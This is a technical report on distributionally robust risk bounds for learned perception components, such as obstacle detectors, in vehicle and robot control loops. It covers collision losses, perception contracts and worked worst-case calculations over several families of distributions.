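# Distributionally robust risk bounds for learned components in control loops

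## The control loop, the learned component and the bound

A distributionally robust risk bound is an upper limit on a system's expected loss that holds for every probability distribution in a stated family, rather than for one assumed distribution. Researchers in control and robotics build such bounds for machines that act on the output of a learned component, which is a module fitted to data, such as an obstacle detector or an image classifier. Testers measure the component's error rate on a dataset, but that rate may no longer apply when the machine operates in different weather, among different objects or with revised driving software. The bound still holds under the new conditions, provided that the family includes them.

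### Once around the loop

A vehicle's state at a given instant includes its position, heading and speed. Its sensors turn that state and the surroundings into an observation, such as a camera image. The learned component turns the observation into an estimate, which in this example is a set of boxes marking obstacles. A planner combines the new estimate with earlier ones and chooses a path, and low-level control converts the path into an action, which consists of steering, throttle and braking. The action moves the vehicle to its next state, where the sensors take the next observation. "Controller" means the whole rule that turns estimates into actions, including the planner.

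Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) write the loop in symbols in *Perceive With Confidence*, a study of a walking robot among furniture. The next state is $s_{t+1} = f_E(s_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action and $E$ is the environment, meaning the positions and shapes of the obstacles. The observation is $o_t = \sigma(s_t, E)$. The loop is closed because the action depends on the detector's output and the next observation depends on the action, so the detector's inputs depend on its own earlier outputs.

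A loss scores one whole run of the loop, and risk is the expected loss. Dixit and colleagues give a run in environment $E$ a loss of 0 if the robot stays safe from every permitted starting state, and 1 otherwise. The risk is then the probability of drawing an environment in which the robot can fail. Detector tests usually score single images rather than whole runs, and this mismatch causes most of the difficulty.

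The rest of this report uses an invented example. A vehicle's detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames. Each run has 50 steps, with one frame per step, and the vehicle collides if the detector misses three consecutive frames. Engineers drive 400 test runs and 4 end in collision, so the measured collision rate is 0.01.

### Why 10% of frames does not give a collision rate

The collision rate of 0.01 cannot be worked out from the frame error rate of 10%, which is compatible with any collision rate from 0 to 1. If the misses were independent, a run of 50 frames would contain three in a row with probability of about 0.0425, and 400 runs would produce about 17 collisions, not 4. But the 10% figure does not imply independence. If the detector misses every tenth frame, starting from a random one of the first ten, it misses each frame with probability 0.1 but never misses two in a row, so the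 vehicle never crashes. If the 50 frames are instead divided into ten blocks of five and the detector fails throughout one block chosen at random, it still misses each frame with probability 0.1, but every run contains at least three misses in a row and therefore a collision.

According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), real detectors' failures are correlated over time because the chance of detecting an object depends mostly on lasting features of the object and the scene. The correlation also depends on what causes the error. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, treats position errors due to rain or snow as independent of one another, but treats errors due to an oncoming car's reflective surface as recurring for as long as that car is there.

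Missed detections can have a large effect on driving. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the perception system of the Apollo driving software with an artificial one that lost the car ahead at random. They used a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous frame was a miss, to vary how often the car was lost separately from how long each gap lasted. Above a detection frequency of about 75%, detecting the car more often did not increase the share of collision-free runs. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect, and with short enough gaps the vehicle could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that in highway-following runs,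 losing the lead vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of cases, because the controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new one and braked late.

The three-miss rule in the invented example is harsh, but this kind of rule is plausible. In the use case of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

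Some errors are also more dangerous than others. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that standard detection scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They converted each error of three detection systems into the braking or steering it would require, and 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. Even the errors above the threshold were often harmless. On one dataset, roughly 90% of the missed cars with a critical braking score were outside the vehicle's path, and were scored as critical because the collision check ignored lanes. A detector that misses fewer cars can therefore be more dangerous if the cars it misses are straight ahead.

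The control loop also changes what the detector sees. A vehicle that brakes slightly late gets closer to the obstacle than any vehicle in the test data did, and the detector then has to work on a view for which nobody has measured its error. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two driving models with identical prediction error on recorded data can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 models in harder simulated traffic. Two error measures favoured in earlier work had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

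*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on the other side. The study put 16 detectors into one driving system and changed nothing else. Average precision, the standard detection score, correlated at 0.81 with the driving score and at 0.90 with the number of collisions. This can be reconciled with the result from Aich and colleagues, who scored whole driving models by how far their outputs departed from an expert's, while Schreier and colleagues varied only the detector. A detection score is therefore a decent way to rank detectors for a given planner. It doesn't give a collision rate, because a correlation doesn't show how high or low the rate is, and Schreier and colleagues caution that a different planner might rely on other cues.

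### The worst case over a family of distributions

The remedy is to score the whole run and state which distributions of runs the bound should cover. Let $Z$ stand for everything uncertain in a run, such as the obstacle positions, the lighting and the sensor noise. With the component and the controller fixed, each value of $Z$ gives a loss $\ell(Z)$. The test runs were drawn from the nominal distribution $P$, and the risk under $P$ is $E_P[\ell(Z)]$. In the example, the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so this risk is the collision probability on the test course, which the engineers measured as 0.01.

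An ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$ is the family of distributions that one regards as possible given what one knows. Often it contains every distribution within some distance of $P$, and the largest distance allowed is its radius; other constructions fix averages and variances instead. The worst-case expected loss is

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} E_Q[\ell(Z)].$$

The supremum is the smallest number that the risk does not exceed under any distribution in $\mathcal{A}$. It differs from a maximum only in that no distribution in the set need attain it. If the distribution in deployment belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, the risk in deployment is at most this number. This follows directly from the definition, and nearly all the difficulty is in justifying the assumption that the deployment distribution belongs to $\mathcal{A}$.

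At one extreme, $\mathcal{A}$ contains only $P$, and the worst case is the ordinary average-case risk. At the other, $\mathcal{A}$ contains every distribution, including some that put all their probability on the most damaging runs, so the bound holds for every possible input. For the invented vehicle, the average-case risk is 0.01, taking the measured rate at face value, but this holds only for the test course. The every-input bound is 1, since three misses in a row can happen. If new conditions shift at most 0.02 of the probability from some runs to others, the worst shift moves all of it from safe runs to collisions, and the bound is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. This bound is still small enough to act on, and it covers many places the vehicle has never been.

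Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's (2024) survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describes the middle position in these terms. Average-case methods assume a distribution that one seldom knows exactly. Methods that guard against every value treat all values alike and can be too conservative for practical use. The survey is mainly about choosing a decision that minimises the worst-case expected loss. A bound on an existing loop needs only the inner supremum of that problem, which is the worst-case expected loss for a decision already made.

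The middle position also has a drawback. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that designing against the worst distribution can make control overly cautious and reduce performance when the real disturbances are milder. The size of this loss depends on the radius. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) bounds a controller's worst-case cost in terms of its average cost, and the bound shrinks to the average cost as the radius goes to zero.

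### Where the approach came from

The optimisation side is older. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newspaper seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The term "distributional robustness" came later from the statistician Peter Huber, who was concerned with outliers. Work on sets of distributions defined by means and variances grew in the 2000s, leading up to an influential 2010 paper by Delage and Ye. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always include implausible ones. From 2013 onwards, researchers turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, usually the one formed by the data. Control engineers had meanwhile developed their own theory of systems that keep working when their parameters vary.

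Learned components entered this research through camera-based perception. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) treated a learned map from images to positions as a noisy "virtual sensor". They bounded its error near the training data, under a smoothness assumption, and designed a controller that keeps the system close to that data so the bound continues to apply. They believed this was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system. The guarantee requires known, linear dynamics, and it limits the size of the errors without assigning them probabilities. More recent work combines the two lines of research. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026), for instance, derives its ambiguity set from a bound on the learned predictor's error.

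### Three gaps between the test and the road

There are three separate gaps between the measured 0.01 and a claim about the vehicle in use, and a method that closes one may leave the others unchanged.

Limited data is the most familiar source of uncertainty. Four collisions in 400 runs do not determine the exact collision probability, even on the test course. A vehicle with a true collision probability of 0.02 would have four or fewer collisions in 400 runs about one time in ten. More runs reduce this uncertainty.

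More test runs on the same course don't account for a changed environment. If the engineers tested in dry weather and the vehicle then works in a district full of glossy parked cars, the detector may still miss 10% of frames, but with the misses in consecutive frames. Only a large enough ambiguity set covers this change.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, keep the two apart in a single formula. Their bound on worst-case risk is the average loss in the test data, plus a term that shrinks as the number of runs grows, plus a term $L(K)\rho$, all averaged over a random choice of controller. Here $\rho$ is the radius and $L(K)$ is a cap on how fast the loss can change as the disturbances change, under controller $K$. A hundred times more data leaves $L(K)\rho$ where it was. (The formula requires a loss that varies smoothly. A loss that jumps from 0 to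 1 at a collision has no finite $L$ in general, so the invented vehicle would need a different loss or a different kind of set.)

Both added terms depend on $K$, so changing the controller also creates a gap, the one people most easily overlook. Suppose the engineers keep the detector and the streets but install a planner that drives closer to obstacles. The effect on the bound depends on what $Z$ describes. If $Z$ describes the streets, $P$ stays the same and only the loss for each street changes, although the engineers still have to find out how. If $Z$ describes the images that reach the detector, or the detector's errors, $P$ itself changes, because the new planner takes the vehicle to places with different views. Researchers call this closed-loop distribution shift.

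Improving the detector can also change the inputs it receives. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that enlarged the detector's boxes until the rate of missed obstacles, averaged over environments and robot positions, fell below a chosen limit. The larger boxes changed the robot's routes, so it observed its surroundings from different positions. In 100 new simulated environments drawn from the same source as the calibration data, the baseline's miss rate exceeded the limit at every level they tried.

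## Measuring what a perception error costs the loop

To build a bound, engineers have to choose a loss that reflects the task, then work out how errors in individual frames affect it.

### Choosing the loss

The 0-or-1 collision loss is easy to interpret, but it gives the same score to a vehicle that clears a pedestrian by 5 centimetres and one that clears him by 5 metres. Its jump at contact also rules out some bounds. A sloped loss avoids both problems. Let $d$ be the smallest gap between the vehicle and any obstacle during the run, and let $m$ be a margin that the engineers choose. The loss

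$$\ell = \max(0,\ 1 - d/m)$$

is 1 at contact and falls steadily to 0 at a gap of $m$. It is never smaller than the collision loss, so any upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the collision probability. With $m$ = 2 metres, it changes by at most 0.5 for each metre of gap. The price is that near misses count. A vehicle that always passes obstacles at 1 metre has an expected loss of 0.5 and never hits anything. A smaller margin brings the bound closer to the collision probability but makes the loss steeper.

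In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) used a graded loss to design a detector for aircraft collision avoidance. The loss was 150 minus the vertical separation in metres when the two aircraft lost horizontal separation. They judged the finished system by a binary criterion, counting the encounters in which the aircraft came within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally.

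A loss that counts only collisions is trivially minimized by a vehicle that never moves. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) exclude this solution for their cruise control system and report completion time alongside safety. A detector could similarly minimize the loss by reporting an obstacle in every image, so Corso and colleagues checked that their safer detectors did not raise more false alarms. An engineer can instead add a penalty for delay to the loss, but the risk is then no longer a collision probability, so it is usually clearer to bound the collision probability and report the delay separately.

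### If the detector misses nothing

The simplest link between component errors and the loss is a logical implication. Let $M$ be the event that the detector misses an obstacle at some point in the run, and let $C$ be a collision. If the planner never collides in a run without a miss, every run in $C$ is also in $M$. So for every distribution $Q$ in the ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$, $Q(C) \le Q(M)$, and therefore

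$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} Q(C) \le \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} Q(M).$$

The worst-case collision risk is at most the worst-case misdetection risk. This bound doesn't require misses to be independent or a model of how the detector works. However, the probability of $M$ depends on the planner.

The difficult condition is the one on the planner, which must keep the vehicle clear of the true obstacles whenever the detector's boxes cover them, even if some boxes are too large or mark obstacles that don't exist. A proof of safety with exact boxes is not enough, because a phantom box may block the only path the proof relied on. The planner then needs a fallback, such as stopping in time. Safety also has to last from one step to the next. Miao and colleagues express this with a control invariant set, a set of safe states in which every state has some action that keeps the vehicle in the set. The vehicle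 must start in such a set, and the planner must always choose such an action. The vehicle must also brake and steer as the planner's model predicts, and an obstacle that is hidden or out of range must either count as missed or be too far away to matter.

Miao and colleagues checked a condition of this kind by giving their controllers the true state in 54 simulated driving scenarios, all of which ended safely. When the controllers used estimates from learned perception instead, 45 of the 54 scenarios ended in a collision or a lane departure. The 54 safe runs support the condition but do not prove it for other roads. If a planner sometimes collides without a miss, the engineers have to add the probability of those runs to the bound.

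How useful the bound is depends on how a miss is defined. If $M$ is at least one missed frame and misses are independent, $Q(M)$ is 0.995 over the invented vehicle's 50 frames. That bound is correct but nearly worthless, since the collision probability given earlier is 0.0425. It is better to define $M$ as three misses in a row, because this vehicle survives anything less. Such a streak can start at 48 places in a run, so $Q(M)$ is at most 48 times the largest probability of missing three given consecutive frames. With independent misses, this bound is 48 × 0.001 = 0.048, close to the true value. Without independence, the testers have to measure the probability of a three-frame streak directly, because the single-frame rate only limits it to at most 0.1, and the resulting bound of 48 × 0.1 = 4.8 is far above 1.

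### If the loss grows with the size of the error

Some components output a distance or a position, so their errors have a size. For these, a sensitivity bound limits how much the loss can grow for each unit of error. Compare two runs that start in the same state among the same obstacles, one with perfect estimates and one with an estimation error $e_t$ at each step $t$. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between their states. Suppose that an estimation error moves the next state by at most $b$ times the size of the error. Suppose also that, with perfect estimates, two states a distance $\delta$ apart lead to next states at most $a\delta$ apart. Then

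$$\delta_{t+1} \le a\,\delta_t + b\,|e_t|, \qquad \delta_0 = 0.$$

If no error in the run exceeds $\varepsilon$ and $a$ is below 1, adding up the steps shows that the states never differ by more than $b\varepsilon/(1-a)$. If the loss changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance, then

$$\ell \le \ell_{\text{perfect}} + \frac{cb}{1-a}\,\varepsilon.$$

This holds for every run, so it also holds on average under every distribution. The risk is therefore at most the risk with perfect perception plus a constant times the expected size of the largest error in a run.

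The constant depends heavily on the controller. For the sloped loss with $c$ = 0.5 per metre and $b$ = 0.2, if $a$ = 0.9, the controller makes neighbouring trajectories converge. The constant is then 1 per metre, so errors of up to 10 centimetres add at most 0.1 to the risk. If $a$ = 1.1, trajectories diverge and the constant grows to about 116 per metre over 50 steps, so the bound exceeds 1 once errors reach 9 millimetres.

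A sensitivity bound fails for a controller whose output jumps, such as one that brakes hard when an estimate crosses a threshold, because no finite $b$ exists. The bound also needs an $\varepsilon$ that holds in every state the vehicle visits. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, point out that perception errors can be strongly biased and depend on the state, unlike the sensor noise in control textbooks. They fit an estimator that returns a set of plausible true states, larger where the perception output is less informative, and train a controller to tolerate every state in that set. The method can fail where very different states produce the same perception output, and it then lists those outputs so that designers know where perception has to improve.

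### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

Neither link accounts for where an error happens. To show how much this matters, we can change the invented vehicle so that three consecutive misses cause a collision only if all three fall in the last 10 of the 50 frames, when the obstacle is within braking range. Farther away, the vehicle has time to recover. Detector A misses 10% of frames at every distance. Detector B misses 5% of the 40 far frames and 30% of the 10 near ones, which also averages 10%. For both detectors, misses at a given distance are independent.

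The probability of three misses in a row within the 10 near frames is 0.007 for detector A and 0.155 for detector B. In 400 test runs, A would cause about 3 collisions and B about 62. A detector that missed 12% of far frames and 2% of near ones would have the same average miss rate as A and B but a collision probability of about 0.00006. If any miss in the run is counted as a possible collision, the bound is 0.995 for A and 0.996 for B, which hides the difference between them.

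How much one more miss raises the probability of a collision also varies within a run. For detector A, a miss in the first near frame raises it from 0.006 to 0.015. After misses in the first two near frames, a third miss raises it from 0.005 to 1. The relevant state therefore includes both the distance and the number of consecutive misses.

Corso and colleagues compute such costs for real perception problems. They replace the perception system with an error model $\pi_e(\epsilon \mid s)$, which gives the probability of error $\epsilon$ in state $s$. Their risk function $\rho_\alpha(s, \epsilon)$ measures the future cost of making error $\epsilon$ in state $s$ if all later errors follow the model. They divide the states and errors into a grid and work backwards from the end of a run, keeping the full distribution of future costs at each grid point. On a desktop processor, the computation took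 under a minute for their pendulum and under 10 seconds for their aircraft.

The subscript $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. The risk function is the conditional value at risk of the future cost, meaning the average cost over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes. It is also the worst-case expected cost over a particular ambiguity set. Suppose an error leads to failure in 10% of futures, with cost 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0$, the risk is the ordinary average, 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it is the average over the worst 20% of futures, 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.9 or above, it is 1. The pessimism is meant to compensate for differences between the error model and the detector that the designers build.

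The risk function has two uses in training. Designers can add it to the usual accuracy penalty, which shifts unavoidable errors in the less harmful direction. For a pendulum leaning 0.2 radians from the vertical, an estimate of 0.4 still produces a correcting push, but an estimate of 0 produces none, although both are wrong by 0.2. Designers can also collect more training data in states where an error can raise the risk most, weighting each state by the risk under the worst error minus the risk under no error. A state in which the pendulum will fall whatever the controller does has a high risk but a low weight.

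In the pendulum experiment, a neural network estimates the angle and angular velocity from camera images, and a run fails when the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees. The controller prevents this if it has perfect estimates. Corso and colleagues measured the average number of steps before failure, capped at 500, over five trials of 100 runs. One group of networks learned from 10,000 noisy examples with the risk term added to the penalty, and another learned from 50 examples chosen by weight.

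| Training method | Steps to failure, risk term added | Steps to failure, 50 chosen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 234 ± 62 | 152 ± 89 |
| $\alpha$ = 0 | 492 ± 6 | 334 ± 102 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 473 ± 18 | 500 ± 0 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 486 ± 12 | 404 ± 86 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.8 | 489 ± 8 | 438 ± 59 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.99 | 391 ± 59 | 273 ± 65 |

Performance fell in both columns at $\alpha$ = 0.99. Corso and colleagues suggest that under extreme pessimism failure may look unavoidable in every state, so training no longer rewards accurate estimates. This is plausible, because once every error has the maximum risk, the risk function is flat and harmful errors score the same as harmless ones. But with five trials and standard errors (the ± values) this large, the results only suggest a decline.

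In the more realistic aircraft experiment, a detector uses camera images to find an intruding aircraft, and Corso and colleagues let the controller climb or descend only if the detector reports one. They simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacts. Adding the risk term alone helped slightly. Choosing the training data by weight reduced near collisions by 33%, and combining the two reduced them by 37%. The weights were highest where there was just enough time left to escape.

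Ordinary test scores barely changed. On 1,000 images with the intruder placed at random in the field of view, the baseline found 38% of intruders and the combined method found 39%. The baseline's reports were correct 78% of the time and the combined method's 79%. This result reproduces the case of detectors A and B in a realistic simulator, although the encounters were nearly head-on, with straight flight paths, and each method had only three trials.

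Corso and colleagues state that their method gives no safety guarantee. It also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the current state. If a reflective surface causes several missed detections in a row, the method underestimates the danger unless the state includes the surface. The same assumption excludes perception systems that combine several frames, as most vehicle trackers do.

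### Contracts for perception

A perception contract sets a yes-or-no limit on errors in each state, instead of grading how much harm each error does. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a map $M$ from each state $x$ to a set $M(x)$ of acceptable estimates. The contract must satisfy conformance, which means that the real perception system's output lies in $M(x)$ in every state and environment covered. It must also satisfy correctness, which means that the loop meets its safety requirement whichever estimates from these sets the controller receives. If both hold, and the contract covers every state the vehicle can reach, the real loop is safe. The argument about missed obstacles has the same form, with "no miss" as the limit on errors. If conformance can fail, the probability of violating the safety requirement is at most the probability that some estimate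 in the run falls outside the contract.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues compute the tolerable perception error for a lane-keeping car. They divide the car's possible offsets and headings into 40 to 160 cells. In each cell, a linear regression predicts the network's typical estimate, including its bias. An optimiser then finds the estimate closest to that prediction that would make the controller break the safety condition. The distance between the two is the cell's tolerance, because any estimate nearer to the prediction is acceptable. In several cells of the finest division, over 90% of the network's estimates fell within the tolerance.

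The tolerance shrank almost to zero where the car was already centred and straight, because the safety condition required that the tracking error never grow from one step to the next. A car with no tracking error can meet that condition only with perfect estimates, even though a small error there is harmless. A badly chosen safety condition can therefore make a good detector look unacceptable, just as a badly chosen loss can.

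Li and colleagues start from the detector's errors instead. For a simulated aircraft landing by camera, they fitted a contract wide enough to contain about 90% of the position estimates. They then removed lighting conditions until they could prove that any estimates within the contract led to a safe landing. One region they removed had nearly normal ambient light but a sun angle that made the runway too bright for the detector. All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions did not.

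These landings also show how demanding the contract is. They produced about 30,000 estimates, and 98.6% lay within the contract. There were still about 14 violations per landing on average, and the proof covers only landings with none. The loop evidently tolerated many violations, but the contract gives no way to convert that tolerance into a probability of safety. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share of acceptable outputs as such a probability, because the share depends on how the testers sampled the states and environments. In the data used to fit the landing contract, for example, the share was 92.4% rather than 98.6%.

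A contract specifies which estimates are acceptable for a known state, but a moving vehicle has only the estimate. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the map. For each perception output, they infer the set of states that could have produced it and pass the most dangerous one to the controller. If the car ahead appears to be 20 metres away but could be anywhere from 14 to 23, the controller acts as if it were 14.

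The corrected loop provably stays safe if the controller is safe with perfect perception, the inferred set always contains the true state, and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The last condition fits braking behind another car but is harder to satisfy for steering, because cars 1 metre to the left and 1 metre to the right of the lane centre are equally close to an edge but need opposite corrections.

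The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. Completion took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to moments when the true state lay outside the inferred set. They had learned these sets from about 5,000 examples, and on test data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem's second condition is therefore false for the system they tested, so the proof does not cover the 33 successes, which are experimental evidence.

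The three steering controllers used the same perception system and the same correction, but the 12 failures were spread unevenly among them. Each controller had 15 scenarios to recover. One failed in 9, another in 3, and a simple geometric controller in none.

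## Choosing the family of distributions and computing the worst case

The engineers should choose the shape of the ambiguity set based on what they know about how the place of use differs from the test course. They need one set if up to one run in twenty could be of an entirely new kind, and a different one if every obstacle could be a few centimetres from its position in the tests.

| What the engineers know | Ambiguity set | Runs that $P$ rules out |
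|---|---|---|
| At most a given share of runs will change, but in any way | Total variation ball | Included |
| Familiar runs will become moderately more or less frequent | Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared ball | Excluded |
| No kind of run will become more than $\kappa$ times as frequent | Bounded density ratio | Excluded |
| Runs will change by a small distance on average | Wasserstein ball | Included, at a cost that grows with distance |
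| Averages and variances | Moment set | Included |
| How each sensor behaves on its own | Marginal set | Included only as new combinations |

The last column matters most, because a set that excludes unfamiliar runs gives no protection against them, however large its radius. Below, $p$ is the nominal collision probability, which is 0.01 for the invented vehicle. The calculations treat this value as exact, ignoring error from limited data.

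### Replacing a limited share of the runs

The total variation distance between $Q$ and $P$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ contains every distribution obtained by moving at most $\rho$ of the probability from some runs to others. For a 0-or-1 loss, the worst case is $\min(1,\ p + \rho)$, by the same reasoning that gave 0.03 for a shift of 0.02. With $p = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.05$, it is 0.06.

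With a graded loss, the worst move takes the probability from the mildest runs and puts it where the loss has its largest value, $\ell_{\max}$. The worst-case expected loss is

$$\rho\,\ell_{\max} + \inf_{\tau}\left\{(1-\rho)\,\tau + E_P[(\ell-\tau)_+]\right\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The infimum is the part of the nominal risk that comes from the runs left in place, and the best $\tau$ is the loss that separates them from the mildest ones.

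According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature restricts this ball to distributions that give no probability to runs that are impossible under $P$. The restriction makes a large difference for a very safe system. If collisions have nominal probability 0, the restricted worst case is 0 and the unrestricted one is $\rho$.

A total variation ball suits a fleet in which a few runs will be of a completely new kind. If 5% of runs come from an arbitrary source and the rest from the test course, the collision probability is at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595, just under the bound of 0.06. The ball is a poor match for a slight change that affects every run. If $Z$ is the camera image and a new lens leaves a faint mark in the corner of every image, no image taken with that lens could have occurred in the tests. The total variation distance is then 1, its largest possible value, although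 the images look almost the same.

### Reweighting familiar runs

The Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences depend on the density ratio $w(z)$, which is the number of times more probable the run $z$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. If rainy runs have $w$ = 3, rain is three times as frequent in use as in the tests. Both divergences average a penalty on this ratio,

$$D(Q, P) = E_P[\varphi(w)],$$

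where $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1) = 0$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$ uses $\varphi(w) = w\ln w - w + 1$, which makes it equal to $E_Q[\ln w]$. The chi-squared divergence uses $\varphi(w) = (w-1)^2$.

A short argument gives an upper limit for every divergence of this form. Define the conjugate function $\varphi^*(s)$ as the largest value of $st - \varphi(t)$ over all $t$. By definition, $ws \le \varphi(w) + \varphi^*(s)$ for every $w$ and $s$. Now substitute $s = (\ell - \eta)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is positive and $\eta$ is any number, multiply by $\lambda$, and average over $P$. Since $E_P[w\ell] = E_Q[\ell]$ and $E_P[w] = 1$, every $Q$ in the ball satisfies

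$$E_Q[\ell] \le \eta + \lambda\rho + \lambda\,E_P\!\left[\varphi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

The right-hand side involves only the nominal distribution, so the engineers can calculate it from test data. Zhou and Liu (2026) explain in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* that its smallest value over $\lambda$ and $\eta$ equals the worst-case expected loss over reweightings of $P$. Mathematicians call such a formula the dual of the original problem. Any other choice of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ gives a looser but still valid bound, so stopping a numerical search early does not invalidate the bound.

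For the Kullback-Leibler ball, $\varphi^*(s) = e^s - 1$, and solving for the best $\eta$ leaves

$$\sup_Q E_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda > 0}\left\{\lambda\rho + \lambda \ln E_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]\right\}.$$

For $p$ = 0.01 and a radius of 0.1, using natural logarithms, the expression is 0.117 at $\lambda$ = 1 and 0.081 at $\lambda$ = 0.5. Its minimum, near $\lambda$ = 0.46, is also about 0.08. The worst-case distribution makes each colliding run about 8 times as probable and each safe run 0.93 times as probable.

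There is also a direct check for a 0-or-1 loss, because only the total probability of collision matters. The worst case is the largest $q$ for which

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \rho,$$

and this again gives about 0.08. Kuhn and colleagues prove a general version. If $\varphi$ grows faster than linearly, the worst-case probability of an event depends only on its nominal probability, the radius and $\varphi$. Engineers who want a collision bound from such a ball therefore don't need to model how the runs differ from one another.

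The chi-squared ball has an even simpler formula. The change in risk is the average over $P$ of $(w - 1)(\ell - E_P[\ell])$, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most the square root of the divergence times the variance of the loss. Hence

$$E_Q[\ell] \le E_P[\ell] + \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

A 0-or-1 loss has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 here, so a radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.01 + 0.031 = 0.041. The bound is exact if the reweighting that attains it contains no negative probabilities. Here the reweighting multiplies the probability of a collision by 4.1 and that of a safe run by 0.97, so the bound is exact. Zhou and Liu put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-squared penalty, so their radius of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 here and gives a bound of 0.054.

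Both balls exclude distributions that give positive probability to runs that are impossible under $P$. If the test distribution contains no snow and it snows on one run in a thousand in use, both divergences are infinite. Neither ball allows what Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review*, call "popping", where a scenario with zero nominal probability gains probability in the worst case.

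This exclusion causes a problem when engineers use the recorded runs themselves as the reference distribution, because every distribution in the ball is then a reweighting of those 400 runs. If none of them had ended in a collision, the worst case would be 0 at every radius, but that would not guarantee safety.

The worst case also depends on the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the radius limits the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ instead, a radius of 0.1 gives a worst case of about 0.128 rather than 0.08. Kuhn and colleagues call the resulting set a likelihood ambiguity set. It includes distributions that give probability to unfamiliar runs, so even a nominal collision probability of 0 gives a worst case of $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.095, provided that a collision is possible.

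### Subpopulations and conditional value at risk

Engineers may know that no kind of run will be more than $\kappa$ times as frequent in use as on the test course, so that $w \le \kappa$. Equivalently, the runs in use are distributed like a subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\beta = 1/\kappa$ of the test runs. If $P$ is a mixture $\beta Q + (1-\beta)Q'$, then $P$ gives every event at least $\beta$ times the probability that $Q$ gives it, so the density ratio is at most $1/\beta$. Conversely, if the ratio never exceeds $1/\beta$, subtracting $\beta Q$ from $P$ leaves no negative probabilities, and rescaling the remainder gives the other subpopulation $Q'$.

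The worst distribution in this set follows from filling it up greedily. Start with the runs with the highest loss, make each of them $\kappa$ times as probable, and continue down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. The runs that receive probability are then exactly the worst share $\beta$ of the nominal distribution, and the risk is their average loss. That average is the conditional value at risk, so a bounded density ratio and a pessimistic average over the worst outcomes are the same calculation. In symbols, for any number $\eta$,

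$$E_Q[\ell] \le \eta + E_Q[(\ell-\eta)_+] \le \eta + \kappa\,E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+],$$

and the smallest right-hand side is the conditional value at risk. The best $\eta$ is the loss at the boundary of the worst share.

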